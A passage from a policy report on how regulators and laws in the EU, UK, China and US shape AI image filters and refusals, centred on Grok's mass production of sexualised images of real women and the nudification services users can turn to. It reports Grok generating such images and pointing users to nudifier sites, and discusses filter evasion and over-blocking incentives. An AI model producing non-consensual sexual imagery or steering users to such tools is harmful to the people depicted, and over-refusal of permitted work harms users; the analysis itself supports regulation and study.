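X introduced its restrictions while several authorities were acting against it. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January, the day that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January. None of these authorities had reached a finding when X announced its block. Publicity, the threat of penalties and the loss of two national markets came within days of each other, so their effects on X are impossible to separate.

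Formal decisions have been much slower. On 26 January the Commission announced an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that the investigation was still undecided on 3 December. None of the three annual risk reports X has published under the Act assessed Grok, and one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

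The Commission's case depends partly on which versions of Grok the Act covers. AI Forensics says the Act does not currently cover Grok's website and apps, so stronger enforcement against X would leave the same capabilities available on a site with the same owner. Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a "related system", so X should have included Grok in its risk assessments. If the Commission agrees, X would have to include it, but the Commission would still have to decide what X must do about the risks.

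Ofcom faced the same limit. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Ofcom could examine how images spread on X, but not the company that runs the image tool. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers audited X and Grok on X using their own accounts and devices.

Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the investigation is still open. It now covers only X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom has dropped the duties to protect children from legal but harmful material for now, without making any finding on them. During the investigation, Ofcom discovered that some accounts without age verification could see pornography that X was supposed to restrict. X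 fixed this immediately, and the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

Ofcom has not yet issued a provisional notice, which would give X a chance to respond before a final decision. It plans another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Canada's privacy commissioner published preliminary findings that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in adequate safeguards from the start. InternetUA reports that the commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the newer restrictions worked. The same article says SpaceX told potential investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok.

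In November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X over sexualized images, and named SpaceX as a defendant because it is now X's parent company (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). They allege that the platform knowingly failed to block the images while publicly promoting its protections (O'Shei, *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*, 2026). *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026) gives a further allegation in its title. On 1 December, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

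The lawsuits could affect displacement differently from the platform investigations, because a judgment against the company that owns both X and xAI could apply to every version of Grok, including the app and website that Ofcom cannot examine in its current case.

### Nudification services

People Grok blocked could also turn to websites and apps made to undress people in photographs. The customer uploads a picture and receives a nude or sexual image. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* describes sites that charge a monthly subscription or sell coins to exchange for images, and reports that more of them can now turn a single photograph into a short explicit video.

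These services had a large audience before the Grok episode. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best known, had 1.98 million visits that month, more than double its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. If Clothoff was among the ten, the other nine together probably lost visitors, which would fit with customers moving from one site to another.

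Visits are only a rough measure of harm, since one visitor may leave at the payment page while another makes 20 pictures. The October figures also predate X's restrictions, so they show that alternatives existed but don't show that blocked Grok users went to them.

Conger and colleagues compared Grok's output with that of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people. Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Videos and still images are not equivalent, and most of the forum's material was presumably more explicit than a bikini picture. But the gap is too wide to be explained by the forum's regulars merely switching tools. A free feature inside a major social network evidently attracted people who had not been using specialist services, or led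 existing users to make far more images.

Grok then helped some of those people find other tools. In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a study by the social media analysis company Graphika, Patane found X users who replied to a picture of a naked or barely dressed woman by asking Grok which app had made it, or which app was best. Grok named nudification services and linked to their websites. One user replied to a government post announcing a planned UK ban and asked Grok which sites the ban might affect. Patane could not tell whether these users wanted the services for themselves or were trying to advertise them.

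People blocked by one tool can also turn to private messaging groups. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* covers an AI Forensics study of nearly 2.8 million messages in 16 Italian and Spanish groups and channels on Telegram, where automated accounts called bots make nude images from ordinary photographs. The word "bot" appeared 16,232 times, and nudifying bots were among the services members wanted most. Members can ask each other for a working alternative, so a block in any one tool is unlikely to stop them for long.

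### Models that run without a provider

Users have more control over an open-weight image model than over one offered through a website. They can leave out the provider's filters, train the model further on photographs of a particular person, or add a small file that someone else has trained for that purpose. No provider sees their prompts, so nobody can suspend their account or tighten the filters later.

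This takes more effort than replying to a post on X. The user needs a powerful enough computer, owned or rented, has to install the software, and may have to try several settings before the face looks right. Someone who wanted a quick joke at a colleague's expense will often not bother. But one skilled person can put the model behind a simple website, where many others can get images without running the model themselves.

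Downloaded models also make displacement harder to measure. Outside companies can estimate a website's traffic, but a picture made on a home computer leaves them nothing to measure until someone shares it. Download counts would not show how much harmful material people make, because one downloaded model can produce no harmful images or thousands.

In the displacement model, *s* therefore cannot fall to zero in the near future, however many providers add filters, because copies of existing models will keep working. A provider's block can still reduce harm if open-weight alternatives remain slower, more expensive or less convincing than its own tool, but the tool's advantage shrinks as downloadable models get better and easier to use.

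### Other places to act

Nudification services depend on other companies for customers, hosting and payments, and each of these companies can interrupt the service. Doing so reduces *s*, while a better filter in a mainstream image tool increases *b*.

| Place to act | What it can stop | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing site | New downloads of a model or add-on | Existing copies and other hosts |
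| App store | New installations of an app | Websites, or apps from outside the store |
| Hosting and sign-in companies | The service's website, or easy registration | Moving to another company |
| Payment firm | Sales of images and subscriptions | Another payment method or an intermediary |
| Social platform or search engine | Advertising and links | New web addresses and disguised adverts |

Model-sharing sites can block a model before anyone has a copy, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan in 2022. Timing matters a great deal, because removing a model after a month of popularity doesn't affect the people who have already downloaded it. A general image model is hard to judge by its possible misuse, since it can draw a landscape or make a fake nude of a neighbour, but an add-on trained to reproduce one real woman's body is much easier to judge.

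App stores can remove apps quickly once someone reports them. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that Google removed three apps from its Play store after Indicator contacted it, and that Google said the apps broke its policy on sexual content. Apple did not reply to questions about three related apps. Removal makes an app harder for new users to find, but some people will install it another way. Patane found YouTube tutorials that claimed to show how to get modified "Undress AI" apps from outside the official stores, though Graphika did not test whether they worked.

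The companies that keep websites running can affect many tools at once. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 nudification sites in 2025. Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. If Amazon and Cloudflare withdrew, nearly three-quarters of the sites would have to find another supplier. A determined operator could probably find one, but the site might be slower or less reliable.

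*Governance of AI-Generated Content* notes that MrDeepfakes shut down in May 2025 after losing a critical service provider. No image filter had affected the site as much. Its closure removed a place to publish and find deepfakes but did not disable the tools its members used, and some members may have continued elsewhere.

Payment firms can affect the people who promote these services as well as the buyers. Patane describes affiliate schemes that pay people a share of revenue for bringing in customers. One service claimed its scheme had generated $2.6 million in affiliate profits, a figure Graphika could not verify. A service that cannot easily take payments has less money to attract new customers. In the UK, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a platform in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, or internet service providers to block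 it.

Advertising is particularly important for smaller services. In January 2025, a site called Crushmate got nine-tenths of its visitors from Instagram adverts, according to 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic*. Meta removed adverts for three of the site's web addresses after a researcher reported them, but about 230 of the same adverts were still running with links to a fourth address. Indicator later counted at least 9,156 Meta adverts for 11 nudifying tools in a period starting on 10 September 2025.

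The services adapt to avoid detection. Patane identified four networks of Facebook pages that ran such adverts between August 2025 and March 2026. The adverts avoided words like "undress" and instead promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos, next to partly covered pictures of women. A filter that relied on a word list would have missed many of these adverts. Some of the websites also contained instructions that would show a harmless page to automated checking systems and the real service to people.

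Removing adverts would affect the largest sites less. Indicator found that the most popular services often get their customers from adult websites and content creators, and seem to have a steady supply of repeat customers. Advertising controls are therefore more likely to keep people from discovering nudification than to stop those who already pay for it.

Patane counted about 45,000 accounts on X, most of them probably automated, that posted more than 74,000 promotions for one service between April 2025 and February 2026. The campaign was persistent, but posts from the ten busiest accounts in one week got little or no engagement. The promoters may have hoped the posts would appear in search results, as other affiliates did when they hid promotional documents on university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's.

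Laws against publishing the images do not necessarily remove the services that make them. The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish non-consensual deepfakes. In the next two weeks, Indicator still found ten nudifiers on mainstream platforms. Two weeks is too short to judge a law, but the services have kept advertising since. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The EU has gone further by banning nudification tools themselves from 2 December 2026.

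### Casual and committed users

Whether displacement cancels most of a block's benefit depends on who makes the images. In an invented example, a tool has 900 casual users and 100 committed ones and blocks 90% of harmful requests. Casual users later obtain 10% of their blocked images, by retrying or going elsewhere, and committed users obtain 80% of theirs.

| Invented example | Casual users make most images | Committed users make most images |
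|---|---|---|
| Images per casual user | 3 | 1 |
| Images per committed user | 5 | 20 |
| Total before the block | 3,200 | 2,900 |
| Total after the block | 923 | 1,811 |
| Fall in harmful images | 71% | 38% |

The filter and the users' persistence are the same in both columns. Only the number of images per person changes, yet the benefit nearly doubles. A provider could work out the real distribution of images per person from its logs, and a regulator could ask for it to find out whether a block had helped.

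The main evidence for friction is the surge itself. Grok's output on X rose 14-fold within days of a celebrity's post, without any new technical ability, so many of the requests probably came from people acting on impulse. Someone who joined in because everyone else was doing it has little reason to pay an unknown website and give it a photograph. Kireyev's study of text chat logs also suggests that friction works, since users retried or escalated verbally after only about 9% of the refusals that opened a conversation. A block also protects people whom casual users would have targeted in public. On 5 January one woman posted a demand that a sexualised picture of her be deleted. A refusal by Grok would have spared her that picture, even if somebody else later made one in private.

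Those who think blocking mainly moves users elsewhere can point to the explicit images on Grok's own site, the indirect prompts that WIRED found, and the 10 million monthly visits to specialist services. Users who move may also do more harm per image. A man who pays for a nude of a former partner may intend to threaten her with it, while someone who makes a bikini image of a stranger as a joke rarely does. If so, the number of images could fall sharply while serious abuse falls much less. Nudification services can also use a mainstream tool's block as a selling point when they advertise to the people it turned away.

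For the kind of image that flooded X, the evidence suggests that friction outweighed displacement. The images were easy to make, the main rival chatbots refused the same requests, and most of the known alternatives required money or effort. Displacement was probably much larger for explicit images, because Grok's website still offered them without requiring an account. xAI could have reduced that part of *s* itself by applying the same restriction to every version of Grok on the same day.

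A broad block on revealing edits also prevents legitimate uses, although this does less harm than blocking battle scenes or health information. It may stop a swimwear shop from editing a model's photograph with her agreement, or a man from putting himself in a bikini, as Musk did, because the tool usually cannot identify the person in the picture or verify their consent. These users can make their picture another way, but the person in a non-consensual image has no equivalent remedy once it has spread.

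## How laws and regulators act on filters and refusals

Most laws do not specify which filter a provider must install. They ban a type of image, set a pass mark for a test or make a company responsible for a risk, and the provider decides which control point to change. A law's wording affects how easily anyone can check compliance and how much permitted work the provider blocks to avoid breaking the law.

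### The EU's ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited nudification systems. The ban, added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

The legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bars a company from offering such a system in two cases. The first is when the system's purpose is to make the material. An app built to undress people could then stay lawful only if it reliably obtained the consent of the person pictured. The second is when users of a general image tool can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material without significant technical modification, and the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent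 this and correct misuse. A tool that produced one nude picture in many thousands of attempts would probably pass this test, but a tool that produced one whenever a user called the request an "artistic study" probably would not.

The regulation's preamble lists safeguards that a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, checks on prompts, classifiers and filters, restrictions on use, and systems for detecting and reporting abuse. The list covers nearly all the control points described so far. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that was adequate in 2026 could therefore become inadequate as other companies' filters improve.

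There is no numerical threshold for how much reduction is enough. If users make 100,000 attempts and the tool blocks 99% of them, they still get 1,000 pictures. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than the preamble. A preamble guides interpretation but cannot override an article, so a court may have to decide. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban began, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so providers must comply before the guidance is final.

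The ban covers only pictures that realistically show genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts or sexually explicit activity. It does not cover cartoons, or partly nude pictures that show none of these. It would therefore probably not cover most of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January 2026, or pictures edited to remove a headscarf. Someone may also brighten an existing nude photograph or change its background, as long as the edit does not expose more of the body.

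The law's narrow wording gives providers less reason to block a swimwear shop's pictures. Consent is harder for them to handle, because it can make an otherwise prohibited image lawful. A clinic may lawfully show a patient how her breasts might look after surgery if she agrees, and the preamble mentions medical simulations as a permitted use. But a general image tool receives only a photograph and a sentence, so its provider cannot tell whether the request comes from the clinic or a former partner. The provider will probably block both, and the clinic would then need to buy specialist software.

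Euronews (2026) reported that the ban would also apply to users who exploit a system to make such content, although the main burden moves to the companies. Lagodinsky, quoted in the same report, explained the focus on companies by saying that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here." The ban prohibits "deployers" from using a system for this purpose, but the AI Act's general definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A man who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph is therefore more likely to face his country's criminal law than the AI Act.

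### Open-weight models and the limits of the ban

Before the EU settled the text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that a ban could be too broad, especially for open-source AI. It argued that companies should not be liable for jailbreaks if they had taken proper precautions and their systems did not explicitly help users make sexual deepfakes. The final text partly matches this position. It protects providers with adequate safeguards, but those safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Under the text, what counts as a reasonable correction also depends on how the provider released the system, including as open source.

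The original developer's liability will depend largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". The developer has a good defence if training away an open-weight model's refusals takes weeks of skilled work. But if someone can do it in an afternoon with a free script, a regulator could argue that the modification was insignificant and the misuse foreseeable.

The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that legislators rushed the prohibitions through an amending law when the AI Act already had a review procedure for adding them. The rush left less time to discuss questions such as this one, though it doesn't show that the wording is bad.

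The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. But for small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act applies the lower of the two. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000, which might matter less to its owner than losing a payment company.

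The Future of Privacy Forum calls supervision of the AI Act "highly fragmented". National authorities share enforcement of the ban with the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office has sole supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and of AI embedded in the largest platforms. This could put every version of a chatbot such as Grok under one authority. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

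On the first day, the ban had little visible effect on the specialist sites. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports research for Green members of the European Parliament (MEPs), which found nine of the ten leading sites still online that afternoon. Together the sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one site that appeared to have gone operated under Estonian law, and a site under an EU country's law is much easier to act against than one run from elsewhere. Still, one day is too short to judge enforcement. The Commission also asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps.

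Some of the harm comes from sites that don't generate images. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs. The search linked 50 MEPs, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. For 22, it found "gateway" pages that linked to AI tools next to the politician's biography or portrait. These pages are not AI systems, so the ban may not cover them, and Shultz and colleagues want the rules to include them. The search found a manipulated image still online for only eight MEPs, so the figure of 50 measures exposure to this trade more than the number of people with fake nudes in circulation.

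### China's pass mark for refusals

China tests whether generative AI services refuse the questions they should and answer the rest. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Under the standard, a service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to produce illegal and "unhealthy" information, and "all other questions shall be answered".

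China's new standard for generative AI services builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee. Companies that offer certain generative AI services to the public must file them with the authorities, and TC260 told those companies to test their own services and submit the results. The new standard is recommended, not compulsory, as the "T" in its number indicates, but it also supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it could have trouble getting a service approved. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question how strictly China can enforce the more demanding parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

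The standard sets a pass mark of 90% for the model's output. Tech Jacks Solutions lists the standard's further thresholds for refusals in its summary.

| What the tester samples | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Content generated by the model | At least 90% contains none of 31 listed risks |
| 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the service should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the service should answer | At most 5% refused |

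The standard applies the 90% rule to the model's original output, before any further processing, so a company with a badly trained model should not be able to pass by adding an output filter. Companies must also keep a keyword library for their filters that covers 17 categories of risk and update it weekly, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

These numbers make the standard unusually easy to test, since anyone with the two question banks can ask 300 questions from each and count the refusals. But a sample of 300 cannot reliably separate services that are close to the pass mark. To pass the first refusal test, a service may wrongly answer at most 15 of the 300 questions. A service that refuses 97% of such questions in the long run would pass about 98% of the time, while one that refuses 93% would still pass about 10% of the time. If the company behind the second service ran the test five times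 with fresh samples and reported only the best result, its chance of passing would rise to about 42%.

Passing the test also gives little evidence that a model will keep refusing determined users, who can repeat or reword their requests. A question bank that the company wrote itself may not contain the wordings that get past a refusal.

The cap on wrongful refusals deserves more attention outside China than it gets. A service that refused everything would score 100% on the first refusal test but fail the second. But the cap covers only the questions in its test bank. DeepSeek, which helped to draft the standard, refused nearly a third of the Wikipedia pages on subjects sensitive in China when Dai and colleagues tested it in 2025. That is compatible with a 5% limit if the authorities consider those subjects prohibited. The test scores measure how closely a service follows the state's rules.

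Counting refusals also does not show whether the answers are good. A chatbot asked about a famine could reply with two bland sentences that leave out the cause, and a tester might count this as an answer. Under the standard, output should fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", so the expected answer on a disputed political subject may be the official one. A test of safe completions in any country would have the same weakness. To avoid it, a tester would have to judge what each reply left out, which takes far longer than counting refusals.

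### The UK's duty to manage risk

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires companies to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on their services and to take proportionate measures against it, but it does not set a refusal rate. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures, and the Act treats a company that adopts them as complying. A company can take different measures if it can justify them.

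Whether the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot lets people do. Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act covers an AI tool if users can share its output with other users on the service, or if it searches several websites or databases. Services that generate pornography are also covered and have to keep children out. A chatbot that only talks to one person, without searching the web, can fall outside all of these categories even if it produces the same words as one that is covered. This is how Ofcom came to have power over pictures on X but not over xAI. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content.

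Companies must now plan for a broader criminal law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, and the government brought the offence into force in February 2026. Shultz and colleagues note that the UK now also requires companies to remove AI-made intimate images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

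The Crime and Policing Act 2026 deals with AI tools made to generate child sexual abuse images. It also addresses the legal risk of testing safeguards against such images. A tester has to ask an image model for an illegal picture to find out whether it can produce one, and commits a crime if the safeguard fails. The UK allows authorised organisations to run these tests. The EU's ban also permits testing, but only where national law provides a defence. Without such permission, outsiders could do little to check some of the most important filters.

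A duty to manage risk can cover things that a rule about refusals would miss. If people shared a wording that got past a filter, a company would have to reconsider its measures even if its refusal rate on last year's test questions was still excellent. The duty could also lead a company to change who can use a feature, or how quickly people can make pictures. But a regulator has to prove that the company's measures were inadequate, which takes longer than showing that 20 answers out of 300 were wrong. Ofcom's case against X, for example, was still open in October.

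The Act also requires companies to have particular regard to freedom of expression when they choose their measures, which at least acknowledges over-blocking. But it sets no maximum rate of over-blocking, and a company can have regard to free expression and still block a great deal.

### Removal and user safety in the United States

The Take It Down Act applies mainly after an image has been made. It criminalizes publishing, or threatening to publish, a non-consensual intimate image, including a realistic fake. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

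The removal duty applies to places where people publish, so it may never apply to a tool that shows each image it makes only to the person who asked for it. The Act can still give the owner of both an image tool and a social network a reason to improve the tool's filters, because the network will not have to find and remove pictures that the tool refuses to make.

The removal rule strongly encourages platforms to take material down. A platform risks a penalty if it misses the deadline, but it is protected from legal claims if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. Someone could exploit this to suppress a lawful picture. For example, a politician could report an unflattering but genuine photograph as a deepfake. The platform would have two days to decide and would face no legal risk if it agreed.

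California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates the output of companion chatbots. It covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service bots. An operator must have and publish a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. For users it knows are children, the operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct.

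The law allows a chatbot to give a crisis line's number and continue the conversation. But people harmed by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while the law has no matching remedy for someone whom the chatbot cuts off too readily. An operator worried about lawsuits may therefore find it safest to answer any mention of despair with only a phone number. The people whom Tang, Qian and colleagues interviewed found some replies of this kind patronising or frightening.

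A referral is also easier to test than the quality of support. A tester can send 500 messages expressing suicidal thoughts and count how many replies include a crisis service's phone number. A clinician would have to judge whether the rest of each reply would help anyone.

### Federal pressure to refuse less

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covering the language models that federal agencies buy. It criticizes one AI model for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, and another for refusing to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of people of other races.

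The order's two principles are that models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and that they should be neutral. Neutral means that developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose its contract and may have to pay to replace the system.

Neither principle defines a measurable error. Suppose an agency's chatbot writes a joke about one religion but declines to write one about another. A tester can show the difference by changing one word in the request, as the Oversight Board did with the names of political leaders. But if the chatbot declines both requests, the test shows no bias, so a vendor could pass the test by making the chatbot refuse more requests. The order also does not specify who decides whether a disputed statement about history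 or sex is neutral.

In practice the order relies heavily on disclosure. Vendors can comply by revealing a model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations, without handing over its parameters. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy, along with a way for users to report bad output. Critics of hidden prompt rewriting have wanted similar disclosure. Customers could have caught Google's 2024 adjustment to Gemini more easily if they had been able to read the instruction behind it, assuming there was one.

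The order binds only federal purchases, but maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two, so it could also affect the models the public uses. This wider effect could be small, because a company can give an agency's version its own standing instructions. Another order with a similar aim, also from December 2025, asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output.

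### Free speech and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government may do about speech, but it does not stop a private provider from refusing any request. First Amendment problems arise when a law requires the provider to block or say particular things.

Providers can argue that their models' responses reflect editorial choices, because a provider decides which requests its model should decline much as an editor decides what a newspaper will print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media platform engages in expression when it selects and removes posts according to its own standards. That reasoning could make a law against "unfair" refusals as constitutionally suspect as one requiring newspapers to print politicians' replies.

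In a separate opinion in that case, Justice Barrett questioned whether a human being has made the expressive choice when a platform's owners hand moderation to an AI tool and ask it to remove hateful posts. The doubt is stronger for a trained refusal than for a blocklist, because a person chose each word on the list. When a model declines to discuss fireworks, nobody chose that particular response, and the provider may not have wanted the model to refuse.

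In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI in federal court in Florida after her teenage son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. In May 2025 the judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the replies were speech, although the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will rule on the question in this case.

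Users' right to receive information may be the stronger argument. If a student asks a chatbot about abortion law and the state has ordered the provider to block the subject, the state is keeping information from her, whether or not the chatbot's output counts as expression. But this argument does not help her if the provider chose on its own to block the subject.

Courts have been skeptical of broad bans on deceptive content. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Bonta*. One required large platforms to block such material, and the judge found that it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. The other restricted who could distribute the material, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment. Neither law regulated image generators directly, but a law ordering generators to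 block satire about candidates would face similar objections.

Laws about sexual images of real people have a better chance in court, because they concern privacy and serious harm to an identifiable victim. Requiring a chatbot to state a fact, such as that it is an AI, is also easier to defend than requiring it to take a position, since courts give the government more room to require businesses to disclose plain facts. The federal order on bias can be defended on the different ground that a government can generally choose what kind of product it buys, though it has less freedom to use its contracts to punish what a company says elsewhere.

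China requires services to answer every question they are not required to refuse. If Congress applied that rule to private chatbots, it would almost certainly fail in US courts. American law can punish some failures to block prohibited content, but it would struggle to cap the rate of wrongful refusals. The EU has more room to do both because its courts weigh free expression against other rights. It calls its nudification ban a justified interference with free expression, and cites as evidence of close tailoring that the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people made without their consent.

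### What happens when only misses are punished

A simple calculation shows how penalties affect a filter. Let *p* be the probability that a request is prohibited, *L* the provider's cost of letting a prohibited request through, and *B* its cost of blocking a permitted one. The expected cost is *pL* for passing the request and (1 − *p*)*B* for blocking it, so the provider saves money by blocking whenever *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *L*).

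Suppose a wrongful block costs the provider 1 unit because it annoys customers, and a miss costs 9. The provider should then block any request that is more than 10% likely to be prohibited. If a new law adds a fine that raises the cost of a miss to 99, the threshold falls to 1%, and the provider should block many requests that are almost certainly innocent. If the law also added a penalty of 10 for each wrongful block, the cost of a wrongful block would rise to 11 and the threshold would return to 10%.

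*B* is usually small, because users who lose work to a wrongful block may never complain. Competition raises *B* somewhat, especially for paying customers, but much less when every rival faces the same fine.

| Law or order | How precise the demand is | How easily outsiders can test it | What it does about over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Precise about images, vague about how reliable safeguards must be | Fairly easy for adult nudity, legally difficult for child abuse images | Narrow scope, no penalty |
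| China's standard | Precise numbers, broad and political categories | Easy with the question banks | Caps refusals of approved questions at 5% |
| UK Online Safety Act | Vague, and depends on the service | Difficult without the company's records | Duty to have regard to free expression |
| Take It Down Act | Precise deadline | Easy to time a removal, harder to judge the picture | Protects good-faith removal |
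| California's SB 243 | Precise about referrals, vague about prevention | Easy for referrals | No penalty |
| US order on bias | Vague | Possible with paired prompts, but open to dispute | Discourages one-sided refusals |

The narrow definition in the EU ban probably does more to limit over-blocking than the UK's general duty to consider free expression. A provider that knows the ban doesn't cover bikini pictures need not block a swimwear shop's images to comply with it. Vague rules encourage over-blocking because a cautious lawyer will advise blocking anything that might fall within them.

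A larger fine can make it worthwhile for a provider to research filters that better distinguish a clinic from a stalker. But the provider can lower the threshold for blocking requests the same day, without making the filter any better at telling the two apart. A regulator who wanted better filters would have to ask for both the share of prohibited requests that got through and the share of permitted requests that were blocked, measured on prompts the provider had not seen. Of the laws and standards compared here, only China's include anything close to this, and in China the state also decides which questions people may ask.

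## Notice, appeal and outside checks on blocking decisions

When a provider wrongly blocks a request, the user usually lacks the information to object. Accountability for blocking has four parts: the rule is public, the user learns that the provider applied it and why, someone can correct an error, and outsiders can check the pattern of decisions.

Suppose an image tool blocks the history writer's painting of a river crossing. If the rule were public, the writer could see that the provider permits painted battles. A notice could explain that a gore filter stopped this one. A successful appeal would get the writer the painting, and an outside check could establish whether the filter stops most historical battle scenes or made an isolated mistake. A provider can do well on one of these and badly on another. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec at length, but when a filter stops a ChatGPT user's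 prompt, the user gets a short notice that doesn't identify the rule.

### What 14 tools disclosed

In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Gao and colleagues studied 14 consumer tools run by US companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney and the smaller image generator Craiyon. In September and December 2024, they saved 51 pages of terms, usage policies and help articles, and found moderation rules on 44 of them. At least two researchers read and labelled every document.

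| What the company told users | Tools, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Users must not get around the tool's restrictions | 14 |
| Certain outputs are forbidden | 13 |
| Users are ultimately responsible for prompts and outputs | 12 |
| Certain prompts are forbidden | 10 |
| Automated filters check content | 7 |
| People review some content | 5 |
| How to report problematic output in general | 5 |
| How to appeal, short of legal action | 5 |
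| How to give feedback on a questionable block | 3 |

The companies explained what they banned in much more detail than how users could challenge a mistake. Most appeals applied only to restricted accounts, not to blocked prompts or withheld images. DreamStudio, an image tool, told users unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt. Six companies explained how to report copyright infringement, for which US law already sets out a procedure. This suggests that companies write clear procedures mainly when the law requires them to.

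Even the bans were hard to find, since only CivitAI, a site for sharing models and images, gathered its content rules in one place. Several companies used the word "content" for prompts, outputs and anything posted in the tool's public gallery, so readers could not always tell whether a rule limited what they could make or only what they could show others.

Twelve companies made users responsible for the output, although users cannot fully control what a model generates. A user who types a mild prompt and gets a gory picture is therefore formally responsible for that picture.

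These findings cover the US versions of the policies as they stood two years ago. A company might also hear appeals without advertising them, though users would then learn of this option only by chance.

### What users of six tools described

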